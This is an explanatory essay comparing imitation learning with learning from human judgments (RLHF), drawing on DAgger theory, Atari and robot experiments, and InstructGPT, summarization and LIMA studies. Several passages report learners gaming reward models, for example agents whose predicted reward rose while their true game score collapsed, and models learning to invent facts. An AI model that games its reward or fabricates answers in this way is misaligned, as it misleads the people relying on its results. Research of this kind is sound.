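Offline training on stored comparisons can also assign credit and blame, whoever wrote the answers. Using the model's own samples helps because they are answers it is likely to give. A comparison between two answers the model would never write has little direct bearing on which of its likely answers it should prefer.

Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, sampling from the policy makes no difference to the result once the human judgments are fixed. Suppose the stored comparisons imply that evaluators prefer B to A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. RLHF fits a reward model with this difference, then trains the policy to earn a high reward while keeping its outputs varied. With the standard weighting of these two goals, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power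 of its reward, so B becomes *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable as A. Offline training sets the same ratio directly, without the computing time RLHF spends on sampling.

The proof assumes perfect optimization and a reward model that can express exactly the same set of preferences as the policy. In practice, however, comparisons by academic, industrial and open-source groups have consistently favored online training. Swamy and colleagues' own explanation for this is closer to claim 1, because it relies on good outputs being easier to recognize than to produce.

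The theorem also leaves out one of the main uses of a policy's own samples: showing them to people. In the theorem, only the reward model scores new samples, and it has no information beyond the stored comparisons. A human evaluator who reads the policy's latest answers can notice an error that no earlier comparison covered. The theorem is therefore an objection to relying on sampling alone, and it does not establish how much new human judgments would help.

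### Errors that lead to more errors

In a task with many steps, an early mistake can put the learner in a situation that no demonstration covers. This problem came up with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive a van in the 1980s. A human driver rarely strays far from the middle of the road, so the network had few examples of how to get back.

Ross and Bagnell gave the problem a mathematical form in 2010. Suppose that, in the situations an expert encounters, the learner chooses a different action with probability ε, and that the task has *T* steps. If errors had no consequences, the learner would make about *T*ε of them. But after one error it may face unfamiliar situations and get every later step wrong. An error at the first step could then cost *T* steps, an error at the second could cost *T* − 1, and so on. Their bound is

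$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost of a policy, π* is the expert's policy and each step costs at most 1. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the learner would make 0.1 errors on average if errors had no consequences, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10.

Imitation can come close to this worst case. For example, if a learner continues an alternating sequence of 0s and 1s by writing the opposite of the previous symbol, one slip makes every later symbol wrong until another slip corrects the sequence. Ross and colleagues cite a formula for an example of this kind that gives 4.7 expected errors in 100 steps at an error rate of 0.1% per step.

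DAgger, the method in which an expert supplies the right actions for situations the learner reaches by itself, has a better guarantee. Apart from a constant, its extra cost is at most

$$u T \varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the road can usually steer back within seconds, so *u* is small. If *u* is 3 in the earlier example, the extra cost falls from 10 to 0.3. But a driver who goes off a cliff cannot recover, so *u* may be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is then no better than imitation's. The two error rates also differ, because DAgger's ε covers the situations the learner gets into, which may be harder to learn than the ones an expert meets.

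Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A linear controller chose the steering five times a second from a small image of the screen. Training it on more of a human expert's laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, which used only one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never after fifteen.

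In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game's future. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the learner that imitated it often got stuck right in front of one. Training on more of the expert's games didn't help. DAgger collected the expert's actions in these positions, and the learner eventually got past the obstacles.

The third test, on handwriting, is closer to language. A program read each word letter by letter, using its guess about one letter to help identify the next. Its accuracy was 82% when it treated every letter separately and 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter. Training on its own previous guesses with DAgger raised accuracy to 85.5%. The gain was smaller than in the games, which makes sense because an error about one letter changes only a small part of the information used to read the next.

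DAgger still relies on demonstrations, so these experiments support learning from one's own samples but not replacing demonstrations with judgments.

On-policy distillation is the equivalent for language models. A smaller model writes an answer, and a stronger model computes its own probabilities for the next token at each step. Training moves the smaller model's probabilities toward the stronger model's. The smaller model therefore gets feedback on each token it wrote, including those that followed from its own errors. But the method needs a teacher that already does the task better, so it offers no way to surpass the best available teacher.

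### Is the quadratic penalty real?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation is less vulnerable to compounding errors than the older analysis suggests. ("Behavior cloning" is the usual name for imitation in robotics.) They consider the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once during an attempt, rather than the average error per step.

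Until the learner first departs from the expert's actions, both face the same situations. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whether the learner acts by itself or only predicts the expert's actions while she acts. If this chance is 1% and *R* is the largest total reward available, the learner loses at most 1% of *R*, however badly it behaves after departing.

They then show that the loss used to train language models keeps this chance small. With *n* demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall is at most

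$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task doesn't appear. If each step is worth up to one point, *R* equals *T*, so the shortfall grows in proportion to length, like DAgger's, and not with its square.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. A learner that errs on 0.1% of steps may depart from the expert in up to 10% of 100-step attempts. If each departure costs 100 points, the average loss can reach 10 points, the maximum under the older bound. Foster and colleagues show that training can do better because it limits the share of attempts that contain any departure. They also construct a simple problem in which no method can improve on the linear growth, even one that can ask the expert about the learner's own attempts.

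Their result has three conditions, and each matters for language models. One requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the learner had to learn each step separately, DAgger could still have a large advantage.

The guarantee also requires that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert's behavior. Otherwise, the penalty for length can return. The kart experiment probably did not meet this condition, since a linear controller working from a small image cannot copy everything a human driver does. It is also doubtful that a small language model imitating human experts would meet it.

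Finally, the expert has to be consistent, but writers choose among many good answers. For such experts, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to *T*/√*n* when every step is worth up to one point, so keeping it constant takes a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the length. Setlur and colleagues' result on imitation has the same rate. According to Foster and colleagues, corrections on the learner's own attempts cannot remove this penalty in general. Setlur and colleagues' learner avoided it because it received rewards.

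Foster and colleagues got mixed results in their experiments. They trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari game player, and the imitators' shortfall didn't grow appreciably as the attempts got longer. In a third task, the one most like writing, a model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with length. They attribute this growth to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert, and the size of the expert's network weights supported this explanation.

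They still expect practice with one's own attempts to help on particular problems, and they construct some where it does. One of these problems has two steps. The expert's behavior in the first step is varied and very hard to reproduce, but the second step can make up for a poor first one. Writing a letter might be similar if the expert opens with elaborate greetings. An imitator has to learn those greetings, but a learner who can ask for help may write a plain one and find out how to continue.

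Another of their constructions is more relevant to RLHF. The expert reports how good each available action would be in situations the learner reaches itself, and the learner succeeds after a few attempts. The number of attempts needed can be made arbitrarily large if the learner instead sees only the expert's actions in those situations, or if it receives values only for the expert's own attempts. In this construction, learning quickly therefore requires both the learner's own attempts and the expert's judgments.

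This is the clearest theoretical case for combining the two changes that distinguish RLHF from imitation. However, Foster and colleagues call a closely related construction somewhat contrived. The expert also provides far more information than a human evaluator does. She accurately values every possible action at every step, while an evaluator in RLHF usually compares two finished answers.

### Can a language model recover?

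DAgger's advantage depends on the learner being able to recover from an error, as a driver can by steering back onto the road. Swamy and colleagues doubt that language models can do this, because they cannot delete a token they have written. They conclude that the usual argument for letting a learner observe its own mistakes doesn't obviously hold unless the model has some way to backtrack.

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Nothing it writes next can make that sentence true. The *u* in the DAgger bound is large, and even an expert who took over here could do little if the evaluator marked the whole answer wrong. It is best for the model to learn not to write "Sydney" in the first place, which an ordinary demonstration can teach.

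The expert could, however, continue with "no, that's the largest city; the capital is Canberra". Whether this counts as recovery depends on how the evaluator scores the answer. A correction like this would look careless in a short reply to a customer, but it might be acceptable in a long calculation, as long as the result is right.

Reasoning models make recovery much easier. They write many intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and developers can reward the final answer alone. A mistake in the intermediate text then adds only the tokens needed to detect and fix it, so *u* can be small.

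If a model makes an error on 0.1% of tokens and can't repair any of them, only 37% of its 1,000-token answers will be free of errors. If it finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, 90% of the answers will have none left. To practice repairing errors, the model has to make its own in training, because an expert's polished solution contains hardly any.

This makes the argument from compounding errors more plausible for reasoning models than for the chat models that made RLHF well known. It fits Swamy and colleagues' observation that developers train reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1, by reinforcement learning on the models' own samples. But this training also supplies rewards, so its success alone doesn't show how much practice in recovering from errors contributes. Demonstrations could teach some of the same skill if experts wrote down their false starts and corrections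 instead of only the finished solution.

### Teaching a model to make things up

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI and the inventor of PPO, gave a different argument in a 2023 talk. Goldberg explains it in his essay and considers it the core reason for using reinforcement learning. The argument applies to questions that a model must answer from what it learned in earlier training, but not to creative writing, or to tasks such as summarizing, where the prompt contains the necessary information.

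Suppose an expert writes demonstrations for 1,000 questions about composers' birthplaces, and the model has already learned the answers to 700 of them. For these, imitation teaches it to answer with the fact it has learned. The other 300 demonstrations are also true, but they are examples of stating something the model had no basis for. The model might memorize each new fact, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it might learn a more general lesson, that the right response when someone asks where a composer was born is to name a plausible town.

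Goldberg argues that developers cannot leave out the 300 questions because they don't know which facts the model has. Writing "I don't know" as the demonstration has the same problem, and it may teach the model to refuse questions about composers in general, including ones it could have answered.

He also points out that a model trained on a stronger model's answers learns to make up facts it lacks, because the two models have learned different ones. It may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the stronger model declined them.

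Judgments treat the same question differently depending on what the model can do. If its answers are mostly guesses, most of them will be wrong and get low rewards. Goldberg suggests a high reward for correct answers, a lower one for declining and a strong penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*, then answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

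$$\frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model does best by guessing, however slim its chances. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. Too high a penalty makes the model decline too often, and Goldberg calls finding the right balance an open problem. The model must also sometimes decline before it can be rewarded for declining, just as it must sometimes produce a right answer before that answer can be rewarded. He suggests starting with some demonstrations of "I don't know".

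This works only if the model has some internal indication of how likely it is to be right. Schulman said on the podcast TalkRL that language models' next-token predictions are generally well calibrated, so that a prediction made with 80% probability is right about 80% of the time. He also said that reinforcement learning gives a model more potential to aim for truth instead of imitating a style. But he thought it would be hard to tell whether a model is aiming for truth, and said models struggle with questions at the edge of their knowledge.

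Penalizing wrong answers also requires an evaluator who notices when an answer is false. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and declining to answer scores 0, but the evaluator accepts half of the wrong answers as correct. Wrong answers then score 0 on average, so guessing is better than declining whenever there is any chance of being right. Developers could raise the penalty to compensate, but they would need to know how often the evaluator misses errors. Without reliable fact-checking, judgments can encourage made-up answers just as demonstrations can.

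OpenAI faced this difficulty with WebGPT, a model that looked up information on the web to answer questions about science, history and current events. The people evaluating its answers didn't necessarily know anything about the subjects. Schulman told TalkRL that judging the answers would have been very hard for them without the sources the model cited.

### Does imitation really cause made-up answers?

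Some readers disputed the argument in the comments on Goldberg's essay. One objected that it may hold if fine-tuning adjusts only a model's last layers, but that developers often adjust all its parameters, in which case the model could learn the new facts much as it learned facts in its original training. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred unfamiliar facts could, however, learn both the facts and the habit of guessing.

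Another reader pointed to Ouyang and colleagues' study of InstructGPT. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% of the time. But InstructGPT was trained with both imitation and RLHF. According to this reader, the study's chart shows that the model trained only by imitation made things up less often than both GPT-3 and the RLHF models. If so, imitation produced the improvement, and RLHF undid part of it.

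A third reader replied that the chart combines models of different sizes. This reader said that in the more detailed results, imitation alone did better only for the largest model, and that its advantage there was smaller than RLHF's gains on measures such as following instructions. Even on this account, RLHF didn't reduce made-up information in the largest model any further than imitation alone had.

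This is evidence against a general claim that RLHF makes models more truthful than imitation does, but it is weak evidence against Schulman's argument. The information was in the prompt, so nobody had to supply a fact the model lacked, and his argument predicts no particular harm from imitation in this case.

Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, the RLHF models tended to decline where they might have said something false, and GPT-3 was worse at this. This fits Schulman's argument, but the comparison is again with GPT-3, so imitation may explain part of the difference.

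The instructions to the labelers may have limited what RLHF could achieve. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. They also told labelers to reward "epistemic humility". Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers tended to reward cautious answers and that the reward model learned this preference. If they are right, the model had learned to sound uncertain about a question with an obvious answer, which is different from declining to answer when it doesn't know.

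Schulman's argument also supports a narrower conclusion than claim 2, because it gives no reason to prefer an expert's corrections to ordinary demonstrations. If the model writes the wrong birthplace and an expert replaces it with the right one, the correction, like a demonstration, may contain a fact the model hasn't learned, even though the expert started from the model's own sample. On-policy distillation has the same weakness when the stronger model has learned facts that the smaller one hasn't. Stored comparisons can have it too, since the preferred answer may contain such facts.

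Developers can also use demonstrations to address the problem. They ask the model each question ten times and compare its answers with an answer key. If the model is usually right, they train it on the correct answer, and if it is almost always wrong, they train it on "I don't know". The comparison gives developers a rough estimate of what the model has learned, which Goldberg's argument assumes they don't have. This method uses the model's own errors to choose the demonstrations, but it requires known answers, so it doesn't help with questions nobody can answer yet.

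## Experiments in games and robotics

Researchers first tested the case for learning from judgments on video games and simulated robots, where a program can compute a true score. Experimenters can train the learner on judgments alone, keeping the score hidden from it, and then use the score to measure how well it performs.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents from comparisons of short clips in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They blacked out the score on the game screens because it would have revealed the goal. Most of their evaluators were contractors, who read a short description of the task and then took three to five seconds to choose between two clips. In other runs, a program replaced the evaluator and always chose the clip with the higher true score. Comparing the two kinds of run gives an idea of how much human error reduces performance.

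### Comparisons without demonstrations

With 700 comparisons, learners nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Human comparisons were usually 50–100% as efficient as the program's, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned better from people. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint about how to walk. Because the researchers supplied that hint, the result doesn't show that the contractors could recognize good walking by themselves.

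The games were harder. Learners trained on the program's judgments matched or came close to those trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually in Seaquest and Qbert, but never in Space Invaders or Breakout. Training on 5,500 human comparisons mostly gave similar or slightly worse results. In Qbert, the learner trained on human judgments never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, however, training on human judgments worked better than training on the true score. A learner that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores, but the contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing one. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

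Christiano and colleagues then taught simulated robots behaviors for which no score existed. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. A second robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and checked the results by watching videos. The backflip is good evidence for claim 1, because a person would struggle to control the robot's joints but can easily see whether it has flipped over.

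The ease of judging these clips is also the main limitation of these experiments. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. For Hopper, better meant that the middle of the robot moved further to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. The original robot tasks also penalized large torques (the turning forces at the joints), but the researchers removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video. Removing it made the test fairer but left out a kind of quality that viewers can't judge, such as whether a robot that runs well is wearing out its motors.

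The contractors could also play the Atari games, since they were instructed to play each one for five minutes before judging it. The agents trained on judgments were compared with reinforcement learning on the true score, not with imitation learning. The experiments therefore show that judgments can substitute for a score, but they don't compare judgments with demonstrations.

### When the learner never finds anything good

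*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared imitation with learning from preferences on nine games, using recordings of an expert game tester playing each one. Some learners only imitated the tester, some learned only from preference comparisons, and some began with imitation and continued with comparisons. Runs used between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons, and in most runs a program generated them from the true score.

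According to the results section, learners that used both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in all eight games other than Private Eye. The abstract reports seven wins, which the discussion links to runs with only about 1,000 comparisons, so the eighth win probably required more feedback.

Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Both games require a long series of correct moves before the player scores any points, and a learner that starts by moving at random almost never completes one. If one clip in 1,000 contained any points, only about one of the 500 pairs that Ibarz and colleagues collected at the start of training would contain a difference for the judge to report. Demonstrations solve this by taking the learner to parts of the game where its attempts begin to differ in quality.

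In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation made performance much worse. Ibarz and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but their other findings suggest one. Points are so rare that most comparisons are ties, so the reward model has little to learn from. Reinforcement learning then optimizes a poor estimate of the reward and can move the policy away from the expert behavior it started with. Imitation is also unusually hard to beat in this game, even for learners that receive the true score.

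The damage disappeared when Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. They paired clips of the learner's early play with random clips from the tester's demonstrations and automatically marked the tester's as better, which produced 1,000 extra comparisons without further work by the judge. The method also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but hurt in Breakout, where the tester had played badly.

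Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 comparisons an hour, so the full set of 6,800 takes about nine hours. The tester's recordings last between 12 and 84 minutes per game. In Qbert, a learner with demonstrations and the smallest number of comparisons did better than one with the full number and no demonstrations, using about three hours of human time instead of nine. Comparisons are slow because each provides at most one bit of information, while a recording contains thousands of well-chosen actions. However, these figures exclude the time the tester took to become good at the games.

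### Doing better than the demonstrator

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the evaluator to a sports coach, whose feedback often helps athletes who perform far better than the coach could. Ibarz and colleagues' scores show how often their learners surpassed the tester they had imitated. In the table, both kinds of learner began with the tester's demonstrations. One then learned from the true score, and the other from 6,800 comparisons by the program as well as the automatic ones.

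| Game | Tester's average | Learner with comparisons | Learner with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

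Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro. The average score in Breakout would also qualify, although results varied a lot between runs. The human tester was weak at all three games and lost at Pong by an average of eight points. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt the learner's performance, and a learner that used only comparisons scored about 1,600.

In the other six games, the learner scored well below the tester. Better judging would not have closed the gap in five of them, because the learner also fell short when trained on the true score. In the sixth, Hero, the learner outscored the tester when trained on the true score, but the true score also gave far more feedback than the comparisons, which covered less than 1% of the learner's play.

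Some of the shortfall arises because a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 100 points beats one worth 10 in the same way that a clip worth 11 does, so the reward model learns the size of the difference only indirectly. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the comparisons didn't convey how much more it was worth to bring rescued divers to the surface than to keep shooting enemies, and the agent never learned to surface.

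So judgments can take a learner beyond its demonstrator, but most of these results are weak evidence about human judges, because the judge in the table was a program with access to the score. Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to judge each game. Learners did better with human judges than with the program only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Enduro was the only game where learners were superhuman under every condition.

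The human judges' poor results came partly from random mistakes, which the contractors made on 5% to 10% of pairs. These mistakes mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest of the problem came from well-meant attempts to guide the learner, in which contractors understood the clips but misjudged the value of what they saw. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalize death, and the learner became passive.

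More recent work hasn't found a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons that is best in general. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, tested different mixtures on four simulated tasks. They first found how much of each kind of feedback was enough by itself for moderate performance, then combined smaller amounts. Demonstrations alone did best on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking with Ant. Adding comparisons did best on the third, and a mixture that also included examples of failure did best on the fourth. However, the demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward, so a capable demonstrator was always available. The method also infers a reward from the demonstrations and lets the learner practice, which gives demonstrations some of the advantages of RLHF.

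### Judging the learner's current behavior

Two of these experiments bear on claim 2. Christiano and colleagues compared learners that received judgments throughout training with learners that received them all at the start. Both groups practiced on their own fresh samples, so the difference was whether the judge saw their later behavior. The learners that received only early judgments did poorly. In Pong, some of them learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

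Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new learners from scratch. This didn't lead to significantly better play in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learners did much worse. They found behavior that the reward model rewarded too highly, so their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed.

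When judging continued during training, this kind of exploitation never lasted, because a trick that the learner used often appeared in the clips, where the judge could mark it down. These results support the practical side of claim 2, which Swamy and colleagues' theorem does not address because it assumes the human judgments are fixed. But in most of these runs the judge was again a program that used the true score, so no trick fooled it, whereas a person who found a trick convincing would have rewarded it.

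### When people don't want what they demonstrate

In all of these games the demonstrator and the judge wanted roughly the same thing, which isn't true of driving. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a simulated route as they normally would. At a later session the students rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students wouldn't recognize their own driving.

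On average, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one of four driving tasks. On each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they believed was theirs, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which one that was. A car that imitated them would therefore have driven in a way that many of them didn't want.

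This reason to use judgments depends on neither claim. The students could all drive, but their driving didn't express what they wanted as passengers. The evidence is modest because the sample was small, the simulator didn't move, and the preference for defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. Basu and colleagues also never asked the students to drive the way they would like to be driven. The researchers doubt that people could do this, but such demonstrations might have removed part of the difference.

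### How much effort judging takes

Even where people can demonstrate a task well, judging might be less tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared the effort each takes. Twelve people answered a robot's questions about which of two simulated movements they preferred. An earlier group of 12 had taught by moving a robot arm by hand. Both groups filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire usually scored from 0 to 100.

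The people who made comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8, against 31.7 for those who moved the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Without the physical item, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing between movements took much less physical effort, but there is no good evidence that it took less mental effort. For language models, the mental effort matters more than the overall score, because neither comparing outputs nor writing a demonstration takes much physical effort.

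In the same study, judges benefited from guidance. When the robot named the aspect of the task it was unsure about, such as its distance from a person, participants reported a lower workload and the robot learned a better reward from the same number of answers. Some participants disliked having to concentrate on one aspect when they wanted to balance several.

The effort of demonstrating also depends on the equipment. *DexDirect* (2026) compares three ways of recording demonstrations with a robot arm and hand. Operators who directly guided the arm reported an average workload of 2.01, while those who controlled it remotely reported 3.08 with one system and 3.81 with another. Guiding the arm took more physical effort but much less concentration. A study that compared judging with demonstrating through an awkward remote-control system would therefore overstate the advantage of judging.

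Comparisons are not always easy, either. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with ten adults with paralysis, who were choosing how an assistive robot should behave around them in a kitchen. These participants fit claim 1's description of evaluators, since they could say how the robot should move but had severe difficulty moving themselves. Covering every pair of options would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 in half an hour and found it exhausting. Describing their likes and dislikes in their own words took about six minutes, and a questionnaire took four. A method that selected the most informative pairs would need fewer than 153 comparisons, but Shankar and colleagues think even this would be too demanding for people with such severe impairments.

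## Experiments with language models: demonstrations against judgments

Unlike games, summaries and advice have no score that is independent of people's opinions, so in the first large experiments with language models, people both supplied the training judgments and evaluated the finished models. A fair comparison between imitation and RLHF would give both methods the same prompts, the same amount of human labor and equally capable people, but each of the best-known comparisons fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

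### Summaries of Reddit posts

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues collected about 123,000 posts with such summaries and used the summaries as demonstrations for SFT. They then collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries from hired labelers and used them to train the SFT models further with RLHF.

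Labelers compared the models' summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' 61% of the time, while they preferred those of an SFT model ten times its size only 43% of the time. For an RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%.

Some of this advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, which could cover more of the post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labelers' choices from the sources of the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. This lowered the larger model's figure from 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the SFT model of the same size.

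Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of the posters' own. The SFT model's summaries earned the top score almost as often as those of the people it imitated, so it had little more to gain from copying them. This looks like the ceiling that claim 1 predicts.

But the posters were writing for other readers of the site, and nobody checked their summaries. The labelers were paid, had detailed instructions and regular feedback, and lost the job if they performed worst. The experiment therefore compares casual writing with careful judging. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not collect "an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations". The comparisons had taken thousands of hours of labor, and the team considered a similar effort on demonstrations too expensive.

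The study also contains evidence that labelers could have produced better demonstrations. When they made small edits to improve existing summaries, other evaluators preferred the edited version about 84% of the time. A model trained on thousands of hours of such edits might have closed part of the gap. Nobody measured how well the labelers could write summaries from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show whether the summaries they preferred were better than any they could have written.

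Poor demonstrations were an even bigger problem in a second test, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The usual demonstrations for this task are the highlights that the news sites publish with their articles. Labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its highlights, and still did by a small margin after a correction for length. A model that imitated the highlights perfectly would therefore have been rated below a program that copies the first three sentences. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the preference was strong. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often one that a reader would have known from the headline, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article.

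The RLHF models summarized news well without any training on it. The larger one averaged 5.25 out of 7, close to the 5.4 of a model of the same size trained on the highlights, although the RLHF model's summaries were about half as long. The SFT model trained on Reddit summaries averaged 4.4. Training on the labelers' comparisons thus carried over to a new kind of text better than training on the posters' examples did.

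### Instructions from customers

The InstructGPT study removed one of these inequalities, because the same team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. Labelers preferred the largest RLHF model to an SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. However, Ouyang and colleagues used different prompts for the different stages of training:

| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from OpenAI's customers |
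|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The test prompts came from customers, who had also supplied 11% of the prompts for demonstrations, 80% of those for rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning. RLHF therefore gave the models much more training on the kind of request that labelers used to test them. Many of the labelers' prompts were variations on a single instruction, which the researchers had combined with different sets of examples. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' prompts and 88 for customers'.

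Another result from the same study suggests that the choice of prompts matters a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. These collections are weighted toward tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas. The SFT model was trained on only 13,000 demonstrations, but they were closer to what customers wanted. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27% of the time.

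Part of RLHF's 73% may therefore come from training on more suitable prompts. The study didn't train an SFT model on demonstrations for the same 26,584 customer prompts, so we can't tell how large that part is.

Judgments also helped the SFT model. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which is usually a sign to stop. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes because this improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, and they used the reward model to choose the final version. Without these judgments, the gap might have been larger.

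### A thousand careful demonstrations

If the demonstrations in these studies were too few, too careless or too far from the test prompts, better ones should reduce RLHF's advantage. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a uniform style and took most of the rest from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories.

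For 300 prompts, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF. These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases.

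The result against DaVinci003 shows that a model trained only by imitation can beat one trained with RLHF, but the two began as different models, so LIMA's advantage may have come from LLaMa's original training on ordinary text. The result also doesn't show whether judgments could still improve a model after careful demonstrations, because Zhou and colleagues didn't apply RLHF to LIMA itself.

The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner, because both models started from the same version of LLaMa. Alpaca had learned from 52,000 examples, but the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers. In tests with a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement. Meta's developers had a similar experience with *Llama 2*, which improved noticeably when they replaced millions of examples from other sources with a much smaller number of better ones.

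Zhou and colleagues explain this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training on text, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style or format to use with users. Their test of conversation supports the idea. When LIMA had been fine-tuned without any dialogues, 45% of its replies in conversation were excellent. Adding 30 example dialogues raised this to 76%, although the test covered only ten conversations.

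If the hypothesis is right, imitation limits a model less than claim 1 suggests, because a demonstration of a good answer about cooking can also teach the model how to present what it already knows about physics. LIMA's Stack Exchange examples came from communities on subjects from programming to travel, and no one person could have written good answers in all of them. A model trained on such a collection can answer well on more subjects than any of the people who wrote the examples, even if it never gives a better answer than the best expert on a particular question.

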